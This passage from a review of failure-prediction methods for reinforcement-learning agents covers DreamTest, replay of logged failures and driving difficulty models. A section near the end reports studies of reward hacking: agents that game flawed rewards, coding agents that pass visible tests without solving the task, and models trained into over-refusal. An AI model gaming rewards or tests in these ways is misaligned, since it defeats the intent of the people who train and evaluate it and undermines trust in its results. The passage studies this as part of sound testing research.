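4. Two further networks predict *d_t*, the probability that the episode ends at step *t*, and *y_t*, a score between 0 and 1 for whether such an ending is a failure.
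5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

During training, the model receives the real observation at every step, but it will not have these observations when it scores a new condition. Xu and colleagues therefore also penalised differences between the *z* the model infers with the observation and the *z* it predicts without it, one or more steps ahead.

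The chance that the episode is still running after step *t* is

*S_t* = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *d_t*),

with *S*₀ = 1. The chance that it ends exactly at step *t* is *S*_(*t*−1) · *d_t*, and DreamTest uses this as the weight of the failure prediction *y_t*. The score of one imagined episode is

Σ *S*_(*t*−1) · *d_t* · *y_t*.

Any probability left over at the last step goes to that step, so the weights add up to 1. Here is an invented episode with only three steps:

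| Step | Chance of ending here, if still running | Weight | Failure prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| 3 | All that remains | 0.396 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.148 |

The high prediction at step 1 has little effect on the score, because the episode is unlikely to end there. This matters because the failure network learned only from the final steps of logged episodes, so its output in the middle of an episode may be meaningless. Taking the highest prediction instead would give a score of 0.90.

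DreamTest generates *K* imagined episodes and averages their scores to get *s*(*c*), the score of condition *c*. The episodes differ because DreamTest makes new random draws of *z* for each one. It also switches off a different random set of the network's units for the whole of each episode, so each comes from a slightly different version of the model. Training oversamples failures relative to the log, so *s*(*c*) is useful for ranking conditions but is not a true probability.

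### Better rankings

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other predictors on parking, humanoid walking and driving, the same tasks Biagiola and Tonella used. One was Indago's pass/fail network, and another was a severity predictor. The other three were Kriging, a polynomial model and a radial basis function network, which are older methods that relate outcomes to conditions with fairly simple mathematical functions. None of the five uses the step-by-step records.

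The researchers split each log at random ten times, using 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Every method was allowed 60 tuning trials. However, the published settings for Indago's network and the severity predictor are the same in all three domains, while DreamTest's vary, so DreamTest may have benefited more from tuning.

The next table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A random ranking would score about the failure rate in the log.

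| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged episodes | 5,099 | 12,000 | 5,779 |
| Failure rate in the log | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
| DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Best rival | 0.074 (Indago's network) | 0.178 (polynomial) | 0.263 (polynomial) |

DreamTest scored three to six times the failure rate, and the best rivals scored 2.3 to 2.8 times. Its lead was statistically significant against every rival in parking and driving, but on the humanoid its lead over the polynomial model was not significant (*p* = 0.074). When the researchers reran the test conditions with the final agent to replace outdated outcomes, DreamTest's lead over the best rival was 97 percent in parking, 12 percent on the humanoid and 39 percent in driving.

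They also tested the predictors on five sets of unusual or extreme conditions:

| Test set | DreamTest | Best rival | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, target spaces missing from the training data | 0.067 | 0.058 | No |
| Parking, starting positions outside the usual range | 0.203 | 0.083 | Yes |
| Humanoid, the 20% of poses with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 | 0.231 | Yes |
| Humanoid, the most unusual 5% | 0.327 | 0.303 | No |
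| Driving, the 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | Yes |

DreamTest and the best competing methods all score higher on the humanoid and driving sets than on ordinary conditions, probably because the agents fail more often in those sets, which raises the AUPRC of any ranking. The new parking spaces remain difficult. On these, DreamTest scores a failure above a pass in only 63 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

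### More failures in 50 runs

A better ranking is useful only if it helps find failures of the final agent. Each method proposed 50 conditions, and the researchers ran the agent once from each. They repeated this ten times and counted only *novel failures*, those from conditions that did not match any logged failure to four decimal places. Each predictor in the table is an ensemble that averages the scores of ten separately trained models.

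| Novel failures in 50 runs | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | At most 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| *p*-value, DreamTest against best rival | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The differences are significant in parking and driving but not in the humanoid domain. The table somewhat overstates every method's performance, because it shows each predictor with the search that worked best for it, which a tester would not know in advance. DreamTest did best with hill climbing in parking and with pool ranking in the other two domains. With pool ranking alone, it still beat every rival in all three.

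Much of DreamTest's humanoid result comes from averaging ten models. A single DreamTest model found at most 12.7 novel failures, and the best single rival model found 11.7. Averaging ten models raised DreamTest's count by nearly nine, more than twice its lead over the best rival ensemble.

The failures were also varied. When the researchers grouped them by the agent's behaviour, DreamTest with ranking covered the most groups in parking and on the humanoid, for almost any number of groups from 2 to 40. In driving, some other methods covered more groups when the groups were broad, but DreamTest covered the most when they were finer.

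### Where simulating the episode matters

DreamTest has two advantages over the other predictors. It learns from step-by-step records, and it simulates each new episode. To separate the effects of the two, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but replaced the simulated episode with a linear classifier that predicted failure directly from the model's internal description of the condition. They also tried shorter and fewer simulated episodes. The table gives the AUPRC on the logged outcomes.

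| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival, without step-by-step records | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| World model, no imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Imagined episodes of half length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One imagined episode instead of *K* | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |

On the humanoid, leaving out the imagined episode made almost no difference. The initial condition is the body's complete physical state, including joint angles and velocities, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this largely determines whether the humanoid will keep its balance. When the initial condition is a parking layout or a track, the outcome depends more on how the agent acts during the episode.

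In parking, the classifier without an imagined episode beat the best competing method by 0.047, and the imagined episode added another 0.035. More than half of the gain therefore came from learning from richer records. The effect of the imagined episode was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

The largest drop is in driving, from 0.393 to 0.177, but this probably exaggerates the value of the simulation. The version without it scored lower than all five competing methods, so a linear classifier may have been too weak for this task. Comparing the full model with the polynomial's 0.263 gives a more cautious estimate of the benefit.

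Cutting imagined episodes in half made failure predictions for the humanoid much worse, which seems to contradict the finding that those predictions hardly need imagined episodes. The drop probably occurred because the failure network learned only from final steps, so it performs poorly on states from the middle of an episode. The weighting matters for the same reason. Replacing it with a plain average, the highest prediction or the last prediction lowered the AUPRC in every domain, to between 0.150 and 0.217 in driving.

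### How accurate are the imagined episodes?

The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. After 30 steps, the typical error in the driving states was 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for predicting the average logged trajectory. The humanoid's figures were 0.48 and 0.53. The improvement was larger for parking, at 0.62 compared with 0.91. The imagined car sometimes continued past the point where the real one crashed, which lowered the failure scores, but the scores could still rank the conditions correctly.

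DreamTest also copies actions from the whole log, including those of earlier, weaker checkpoints. Xu and colleagues propose using the real agent's actions in future versions.

World models for robots often fail to identify which of two similar conditions is riskier, a comparison that failure search needs. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 60 pairs of similar conditions in a simulator. Within each pair, a small change in an object's position, orientation or size had lowered the robot's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The best model for each type of change identified the riskier condition in only 59 to 76 percent of pairs, and 95.2 percent of all predictions understated the drop in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a robot's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Only two of the seven models predicted any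 decline, and both put it at 20 percentage points.

One reason may be a lack of failures in the training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a published world model on 484 action sequences that had failed when carried out. The model rated 79 percent of them as likely successes, and overall it separated failures from successes no better than chance. Further training on failed and successful variations of the same tasks reduced the share of failures rated as likely successes to 30 percent. The model then scored a success above a failure in 74 percent of pairs, but it also misjudged more of the successes. DreamTest partly avoids the lack of failures because an agent's training log already contains some.

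### Finding the same failures again

The novelty rule made a large difference in driving. DreamTest with the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of logged failures. The other 3.8 were new and typically showed a single kind of behaviour. The genetic algorithm starts from logged failures, and Xu and colleagues think DreamTest's accuracy kept the search close to them. Some less accurate predictors found more new failures with the same algorithm, perhaps because their errors moved the search further away.

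This casts doubt on some earlier counts. Biagiola and Tonella did not remove repeats from the 42 driving failures that their best genetic search found. If nine in ten were repeats, only about four would be new, slightly fewer than the five that ranking found. The real share could be quite different because the log was different. Bartlett and colleagues' count of unique failures can also include failures that were already in the log. Ranking draws new conditions at random, so its counts should contain few repeats, if any.

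A repeated failure is still useful because it proves that the final agent has not overcome that weakness, and a tester who needs only one failure can stop there. But replaying the log would have found the same failure without a predictor. Before running the agent, a search could also check each proposed condition against the log in almost no time.

The rule is also lenient because changing a track by a thousandth of a unit can be enough to make a failure count as novel. Two novel failures can be nearly identical.

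### Costs

One DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train for parking or the humanoid and an hour for driving, while Indago's network takes less than 10 minutes. Training an ensemble of ten DreamTest models therefore takes more than three hours, or ten hours for driving. Once trained, the ensemble can rank 3,000 conditions in about 30 seconds.

The agent then failed for the first time after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs, depending on the domain and search. The rival methods took between 1 and 48 runs, and some combinations found no failures in 50 runs. A full set of 50 runs with ranking took 2 to 30 minutes. In the driving domain, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours because it repeatedly failed to construct valid tracks.

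Fifty driving runs with ranking took 25 to 30 minutes, or about half a minute each. In the ten hours needed to train the ensemble, a tester could run about 1,200 random episodes. A tester who needed just one failure would therefore save time by training the ensemble only if the car failed less than about once in 1,200 episodes. For a single model, the threshold is about one in 120.

### Why the savings are so much smaller than in 2018

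DreamTest could not have matched the saving factors of 198 and 3,100 that Uesato and colleagues reported, because the agents it tested fail too often. The saving factor cannot exceed 1/*p*, where *p* is the agent's failure rate. The table estimates this limit from random testing, assuming at most 0.7 failures in 50 runs for driving.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs per failure (the ceiling) | 100 | At least 12.5 | At least 71 |
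| DreamTest runs per novel failure | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Saving factor | 29 | At least 5 | At least 17 |
| Precision | 29% | 43% | 24% |

The driving ceiling is uncertain. At the failure rate in the log, 50 random runs would produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. The logged tracks may have been harder than the ones randomly generated for this test.

A method's precision is also the share of the ceiling it reaches, and DreamTest did well by this measure. On the humanoid, 43 percent of its runs ended in a novel failure, while only 3 percent of the guided runs in the 2018 study ended in a fall. The saving was still far larger in the 2018 study, because its humanoid almost never fell.

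## When do an agent's weaker versions stop predicting its failures?

A failure predictor learns from weaker versions of the agent, so it works only if their failures resemble those of the final agent. The resemblance can break down in four ways. Very early versions fail from almost every initial condition, so their failures are little help in identifying the dangerous ones. The agent may later learn to handle the exact conditions in which it once failed. Random movements during training may cause a failure that has nothing to do with the condition. The finished agent may also fail in a way that no earlier version did. Testers can filter out many misleading records, and good records can outweigh the misleading ones that remain, but the logs of earlier versions contain no examples of an entirely new kind of failure.

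### Failures from the start of training

At the start of training, an agent acts roughly at random and fails whatever the condition. Suppose a driving log contains 10,000 episodes, 1 percent of them on sharp tracks. In the first 1,000 episodes, the car crashes 95 percent of the time on both sharp and ordinary tracks. After that, it crashes 20 percent of the time on sharp tracks and 0.2 percent of the time on ordinary ones.

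| Crash rate | Sharp tracks | Ordinary tracks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 27.5% | 9.7% | 2.8 |
| Without the first 1,000 episodes | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

The early crashes hide most of the difference, though they do not reverse the order. This matters most for rare kinds of track. In the whole log, about 6.5 percent of groups of ten ordinary tracks would have three or more crashes by chance, so three crashes on ten tracks of some unusual shape would be weak evidence that the shape makes crashes more likely. Without the early episodes, even two crashes in a group of ten would happen by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 groups.

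Biagiola and Tonella tried discarding between 5 and 80 percent of each log. Their pass/fail predictors worked best when they discarded the first 50 percent for parking, 10 percent for the humanoid and 30 percent for driving. Their severity predictors, which they trained on logs from other agents, worked best when they discarded 10, 30 and 5 percent, respectively. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 27 percent of the humanoid's log and 44 percent of the driving log.

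These figures do not suggest a general rule, and chance may explain some of the differences. Biagiola and Tonella combined nine filters with four network sizes and trained each combination ten times. They picked the winner by its precision on part of the log, so its filter may not be the best one for predicting the final agent's failures.

Failures are scarce, so discarding too much of the log is also a risk. A cut at a fixed point can miss later setbacks, such as when the performance of Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid dropped after the initial phase of training. Testers could instead discard any stretch of the log in which the agent fails very often.

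### Failures caused by random movements

Some failures in the log result from the random actions that agents take during training. The 2018 driving agent crashed about half as often once it stopped taking them.

Suppose that 1 percent of a humanoid's starting poses are dangerous. Without noise, it falls from 20 percent of these and never from the others. Noise adds a 2 percent chance of falling from any pose. In 10,000 noisy episodes, the humanoid falls about 220 times, and about 198 of those falls start from harmless poses. Rerunning it without noise from all 220 poses would therefore waste about nine runs in ten on poses from which it never falls. A predictor can still learn from these falls, because the noisy humanoid falls about 11 times as often from a dangerous pose as from a harmless one.

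A tester can also prioritize failures of the less noisy copies. Uesato and colleagues did this when they reran the humanoid from poses where it had fallen. Starting with the most recent falls, regardless of noise, worked only slightly worse, which suggests that noise was not the main reason most of the old falls did not happen again.

### Running the old failures again

*Replay* means running the final agent on the exact initial conditions in which earlier checkpoints failed. It needs no predictor and directly measures how many of those failures remain.

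For the 2018 humanoid, very few did. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of the five agents' average numbers of episodes needed to find a fall.

| Method | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Replay, then random testing if replay finds nothing | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| Predictor with pool ranking | 19 | 33 | 56 |

Poses from which the humanoid had once fallen were about 11 times as dangerous as random poses (comparing medians), but the final agent still stayed up in nearly every replay. A predictor trained on the same log found a fall about 300 times sooner than replay did. This is the best evidence that old failures, taken together, can show which poses are dangerous even if they hardly ever recur.

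Replay found no falls for one of the five agents. The researchers then switched to random testing, so the replayed episodes only added to the number they had to run.

In driving, replay was hardly possible because the developers had trained the cars on sharper turns than those in the final test. Fewer than 20 of the tracks with logged crashes could occur in the test, and none of those tracks made the final agent crash.

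Old failures recurred more often for the agents that Biagiola and Tonella tested. The table compares replay with their two best searches, both of which started from logged failures.

| Failures in 100 tests | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replay | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Hill climbing with gradients | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm with gradients | 27 | 4 | 42 |

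In parking, replay found more failures than either hill climbing or the genetic algorithm. The failures it found were as varied as those from hill climbing and more varied than those from the genetic algorithm. On the humanoid, replay was no better than random testing. In driving, it found far fewer failures than the genetic algorithm, but the ones it found covered more kinds of behaviour.

Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both replay and search, because the two tend to find different failures. They pooled the failures from replay and one search, grouped similar ones and calculated the *Gini purity* of each group. If replay found a share *s* of the failures in a group, the purity is *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if one method found them all. The average purity was 0.68 with hill climbing and 0.81 with the genetic algorithm, equivalent to splits of about 80 to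 20 and 89 to 11. Small groups inflate these averages, since a group with a single failure always has a purity of 1.

The researchers trained other agents under easier conditions to test whether a search would still work once the old failures were no longer useful. Replay found 1 failure in parking, 1 on the humanoid and 2 in driving. Hill climbing found 3 in each domain with a pass/fail predictor, and 3, 12 and 10 with a severity predictor. A predictor can therefore remain useful after replay stops working, although the pass/fail predictor's lead over replay was not significant in driving.

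The comparison may understate replay's performance in two of the three domains, because the logs contained only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures to replay. Biagiola and Tonella do not say whether they repeated these conditions to reach 100 tests. If they ran each one once, about 6 percent of the parking replays and 15 percent of the driving replays failed, a higher rate than either predictor achieved in those domains. When a log contains so few failures, a tester can replay them all before starting a search.

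### How many labels are out of date?

Xu and colleagues reran the final agent on most of the conditions in their three logs, including those it had passed. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from their counts and failure rates.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in the log, passed now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
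| Passed in the log, failed now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Share of logged failures that the final agent passed | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Share of the final agent's failures that were passes in the log | 30% | 57% | 44% |

For parking, about 118 of the 4,547 log entries (2.6 percent) were failures. The final agent passed 71 of these and failed the other 47. It also failed 20 conditions that earlier versions had passed, which make up 30 percent of its 67 failures.

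Only 2 to 10 percent of all labels changed, but this understates how much the failures changed, because most labels are passes and stayed passes. On the humanoid, more than half of the logged failures disappeared, and more than half of the final agent's failures were new, so replaying the logged failures would not reveal them.

Some labels may have changed by chance rather than because the agent changed. If an agent fails from a condition with probability *f\**, then over two runs it fails and then passes with probability *f\**(1 − *f\**), and passes and then fails with the same probability. Chance alone therefore produces about equal numbers of changes in both directions.

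The humanoid's results fit this pattern. The two counts differ by 33, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 29, the square root of the 845 changes. An unchanged agent would give nearly the same results if, after falling once from a pose, it fell again from that pose 41 percent of the time. Chance could explain at most about twice the smaller count, or 812 of the 845 changes.

In driving, chance could explain up to 454 of the 518 changes. Chance is unlikely to explain the 64 extra failures, so the final agent seems slightly worse on these tracks than the versions in the log. In parking, simulator randomness should explain almost none of the changes, because only the humanoid and driving simulators are random. The parking agent really did improve, although random movements during training may have caused some of its old failures.

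These are upper limits, because the counts would also be equal if the humanoid had improved on some poses and got worse on as many others. Running the final agent twice from each pose would distinguish this from chance, but Xu and colleagues ran it only once and acknowledge that single outcomes are noisy.

### Outcomes change faster than rankings

Predictors trained on the old labels ranked the new outcomes almost as well as the old ones. The table gives the results for DreamTest. AUPRC depends on the failure rate, so the table also shows AUPRC divided by that rate. The last two rows give the share of failure-pass pairs in which DreamTest scores the failure higher, a measure that does not depend on the failure rate.

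| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC, old outcomes | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| AUPRC, new outcomes | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| AUPRC / failure rate, old outcomes | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| AUPRC / failure rate, new outcomes | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pairs in the right order, old outcomes | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Pairs in the right order, new outcomes | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The AUPRC fell noticeably only in parking, where failures had become almost half as common, and even there it rose relative to the failure rate. Indago's pass/fail network was similarly stable, scoring 0.074 and 0.061 in parking, 0.153 and 0.149 on the humanoid, and 0.213 and 0.235 in driving.

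A single outcome can change by luck or after a small improvement in the agent. A predictor combines the outcomes of many similar conditions, so its ranking changes only if a whole group of conditions becomes safer or more dangerous relative to the others.

However, this was an easy test of whether rankings carry over to stronger agents. Compared with the versions in their logs, the parking agent failed about half as often, the humanoid almost as often, and the driving agent slightly more often. A ranking is unlikely to go out of date if the agent hardly improves. The 2018 humanoid is a much harder case because it almost never fell by the end. The evidence in that case comes from how quickly the search found falls.

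### Reliability that rises and falls

Across the 50 humanoid checkpoints from 2018, the failure rate went up and down as training progressed, although average reward usually keeps rising in this kind of training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that falls are so rare late in training that the agent gets little practice at avoiding them, so its failure rate can drift as it learns other things.

Despite this drift, the predictor still helped find falls quickly. The drift seems to have changed how often the humanoid fell more than which poses were dangerous.

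Even one training update can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained agents on four simulated movement tasks. They made many copies of an agent, updated each copy once with a different random batch of data, and measured the total reward each copy then earned. With a standard training method, the standard deviation of this reward ranged from 106 to 799 across the tasks, and was highest on Walker2D, a two-legged walker. A method that discourages updates likely to produce extreme results reduced the Walker2D figure to 196. The study did not compare failures from particular starting conditions, so these swings in reward may not mean that different conditions became dangerous.

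*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a language model can also perform well at one checkpoint and poorly at another from a nearby training step.

Two studies of training data suggest how long old records stay useful. In a common training method, a language model answers each problem several times and learns from it only if some answers earn more reward than others. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that many problems changed between high, low and zero usefulness from training step 500 to step 1,000, so old records no longer showed which problems suited the current model. *Prompt replay* (2026) greatly reduced the number of useless problems by reusing ones that had recently produced both right and wrong answers. The model reached high accuracy sooner, although ordinary training eventually caught up. Recent outcomes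 can be informative even when older ones are not, but neither study dealt with rare failures.

### Failures that only stronger agents have

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its weaker versions. This can happen when a stronger agent discovers a strategy that weaker versions could not find or carry out.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found several examples of *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. For each simulation, they defined a true goal and trained agents on rewards that were flawed versions of it, nine in all. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five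 of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those five cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

In one example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal is a short average journey, but the agent earns reward for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never have to brake. This raises the average speed but leaves the stopped car stuck. The agents with smaller networks never did this, so a log of their episodes would contain no such failures to learn from.

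Longer training can also lead to reward hacking. In the Atari game, the true goal was to survive while flying smoothly, but the reward put too little weight on smoothness. The agent's performance on the true goal improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

These results are a warning, but they do not directly test failure predictors. Most of the comparisons are between separately trained networks of different sizes, not checkpoints of one agent. The new behaviour is also common. If a network always keeps the car on the ramp, a tester who measures journey times would find the problem in a few random episodes. Predictors are meant for rare failures, and Pan and colleagues did not study whether new rare failures appear as agents improve.

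A new and rare failure would be very hard to find with pool ranking. Suppose the final agent fails in one in 10,000 conditions, and the predictor scores all of these failure conditions in the lower half. Pool ranking with 1,000 candidates would run a failure condition only if all 1,000 came from the lower half, which has a probability of (1/2)^1,000. In practice, the search would never find the failure, while random testing would find it after 10,000 episodes on average.

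More recent studies show that stronger language models do not always cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. A large gap suggests that the agent wrote code to pass the visible tests without solving the whole task. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the best models had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across the models it tested. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. That difference is uncertain because *EvilGenie* included only nine ambiguous problems.

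The type of training may matter more than general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Learning from the earlier version would lose its usual advantage here, since 1,000 episodes would give about 6 failures from DeepSeek-V3 and 139 from R1-Zero. The review treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and does not conclude that larger models generally exploit loopholes more.

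*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on a flawed reward can create failures in models that work with images and text. For example, a model may start refusing harmless requests if the reward favours refusing too much. In one experiment, a small model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for using the right format. Training multiplied its reward by 4.7 but its accuracy by only 1.1.

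These studies measure how often models cheat, but they do not test whether stronger models cheat on the same tasks as weaker ones.

### Checks a tester can run

Without running new episodes, a tester can check whether a ranking carries over to later versions of the agent by training the predictor on the earlier part of the log and testing it on later parts. Xu and colleagues, like Biagiola and Tonella, split their logs at random, so the predictor's training and test data both came from all stages of the agent's training. A random split does not show how well a predictor works on versions of the agent later than those it was trained on.

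The next table gives an invented example. The predictor learns from the first half of a 200,000-episode log, and the tester checks its scores on three later parts of 20,000 episodes each.

| Part of the log | Failure rate | Failure rate in the top-scored 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 70–80% | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 90–100% | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |

Between the first two parts, the agent becomes twice as reliable, but the top-scored conditions still fail 20 times as often as average. In the last part, that ratio falls to 4, because only 4 of the 200 top-scored conditions fail, when 20 would have failed at the old ratio. The ranking is going out of date, and the tester should train the predictor on newer episodes before relying on it. This check requires enough failures in the log to measure the ratio, so it cannot show what happens once the agent almost never fails.

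The tester can also run the final agent on the conditions from perhaps 50 logged failures. If it fails on 20 of them, the log is still relevant, and the tester has already found 20 failures. If it fails on none, the predictor may still be good, as the 2018 humanoid shows. Rerunning any conditions where the agent failed helps to separate chance from changes in the agent. If it fails again on about 40 percent of those 20, the same rate as on the first run, the old labels are about as reliable as new ones.

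The tester can track how often the agent fails during the guided search. If the agent still fails in 20 percent of guided runs, as recent checkpoints did, the chance of seeing no failures in 14 runs is below 5 percent. At a rate of 3 percent, it takes 99 runs for the chance to fall that low. A long series of passes might mean that the ranking is out of date or that the agent has become more reliable. To tell which, the tester can run the same search on several recent checkpoints and compare their guided failure rates with their ordinary failure rates in the log. The ranking still works if both rates halve from one checkpoint to the next, but not if the guided rate falls by 90 percent while the ordinary rate only halves.

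None of these checks reliably reveals a rare failure that appears only in the final agent, so the tester also needs some random runs. If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes, the tester needs about 30,000 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

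## Can the failures of other agents predict those of a new one?

A tester outside the company that built an agent seldom has its training log, and the developers of a new agent may not have a useful log yet. Both may have records of how other agents performed, and those records carry information about a new agent. A model trained on the simulated crashes of several driving systems identified the situations in which a different system crashed more often, and when some language-model agents fail a task, others tend to fail it too. But the agents in these experiments failed in about 1 to 77 percent of cases, so none of the experiments shows that other agents' records can be used to find a failure as rare as the humanoid's falls.

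The humanoid's earlier checkpoints had the same body and network design as the final agent, and most of the same training, but separately built agents may share none of these. Under the product formula, their failure records help predict a new agent's failures only if *g*, the danger of each initial condition, is similar across agent designs.

### A difficulty model for driving

Waymo records what happens around its cars and later replays short segments in simulation, with the car controlled by an experimental *planner*, the part of the software that decides where the car goes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used the results to train a *difficulty model*, which estimates how likely a segment is to end badly. The training data required no extra simulations, because the company runs them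 anyway.

The model works in three steps:

1. A program draws two maps of the segment from above. One shows the recorded path of Waymo's car, and the other shows the road and the paths of everyone else.
2. A neural network turns the maps into a list of numbers. It learned to do this by telling whether two maps came from the same segment, which requires no record of failures.
3. A smaller network turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It learned from 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which none did.

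The 80,000 safe segments are a small sample of those available. The researchers discarded the rest because failures were so rare. Discarding them made the scores much too high to be probabilities, but the scores can still be used for ranking, as they could when Indago gave failures extra weight.

The model receives no description of the planner. Bronstein and colleagues instead trained it on several planners from different regions, so that the peculiarities of any one planner would matter less. An invented example shows what this can and cannot achieve:

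| Situation | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C | Average | New planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Roundabout | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Tram crossing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

A model trained only on planner A would rank roundabouts first, although the new planner handles them well. A model trained on all three planners would rank left turns first, which is more useful. But the older records contain no evidence that tram crossings are dangerous, and the new planner crashes most often there.

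The researchers then applied the difficulty model, unchanged, to a new planner that had learned by imitating recorded driving. They had collected the planner's data more than six months after the difficulty model's data. The new planner's collision rate rose clearly with predicted difficulty. The planner also left the road and strayed from its route more often in segments with high difficulty scores, even though the difficulty model had learned only from collisions and near misses.

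Part of this may be easy to predict. In about half of a random sample of segments, Waymo's car was the only moving road user, so a planner had little to collide with. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule for discarding such segments might replace the model.

The new planner also seems to have been much less reliable than the ones that supplied the training data. The researchers kept fewer than one in 100 of the safe segments, so the original data must have held at least 8 million of them, and the older planners failed in fewer than one segment in 1,000. The new planner collided in about 1.5 percent of ten-second segments, or once in roughly 11 minutes of driving. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the new planner's includes collisions that other road users caused. Still, the difficulty model was probably trained on stronger agents and used to predict the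 failures of a weaker one, while someone testing an improved agent needs to predict a stronger agent's failures from those of weaker ones.

Bronstein and colleagues used the model to choose training cases, not test cases. They trained the new planner on different selections from more than 5 million segments, then measured how often it failed on 20,000 ordinary ones. The planner failed if it collided, left the road or strayed from the route.

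| Training segments | Collision rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards harder segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

The researchers report that the gradual shift reduced collisions by 15 percent and departures from the route by 14 percent. Ten times as much ordinary data made no significant difference. The reduction in collisions is about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain.

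These gains do not measure how many test runs the model would save. A tester who ran only the highest-scoring tenth of segments could find failures at most ten times as fast as with random testing, and only if every collision occurred in that tenth. Running only the highest-scoring hundredth could in principle find them nearly 70 times as fast, the limit set by the collision rate of 1.5 percent. An outside tester would also need records like Waymo's, which few organisations have.

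### Predicting a robot's failures without running it

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how a robot arm would perform under changed conditions before running it under any of them. They used no records of individual failures, from this robot or others. They needed only ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras and its success rate in ordinary conditions, which was about 65 percent. The method has five steps:

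1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary episodes. An image-editing model adds a change to each, such as red lighting or a person beside the table.
2. Feed each edited photograph to the robot's control network and record the network's internal description of the scene.
3. Measure how far this description lies from the most similar descriptions of ordinary scenes.
4. Count the scene as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 35 percent of ordinary scenes exceed it, which matches the robot's ordinary failure rate.
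5. Predict that the robot will succeed in the share of scenes that are not abnormal.

If 90 of 100 edited photographs exceed the threshold, for example, the predicted success rate is 10 percent.

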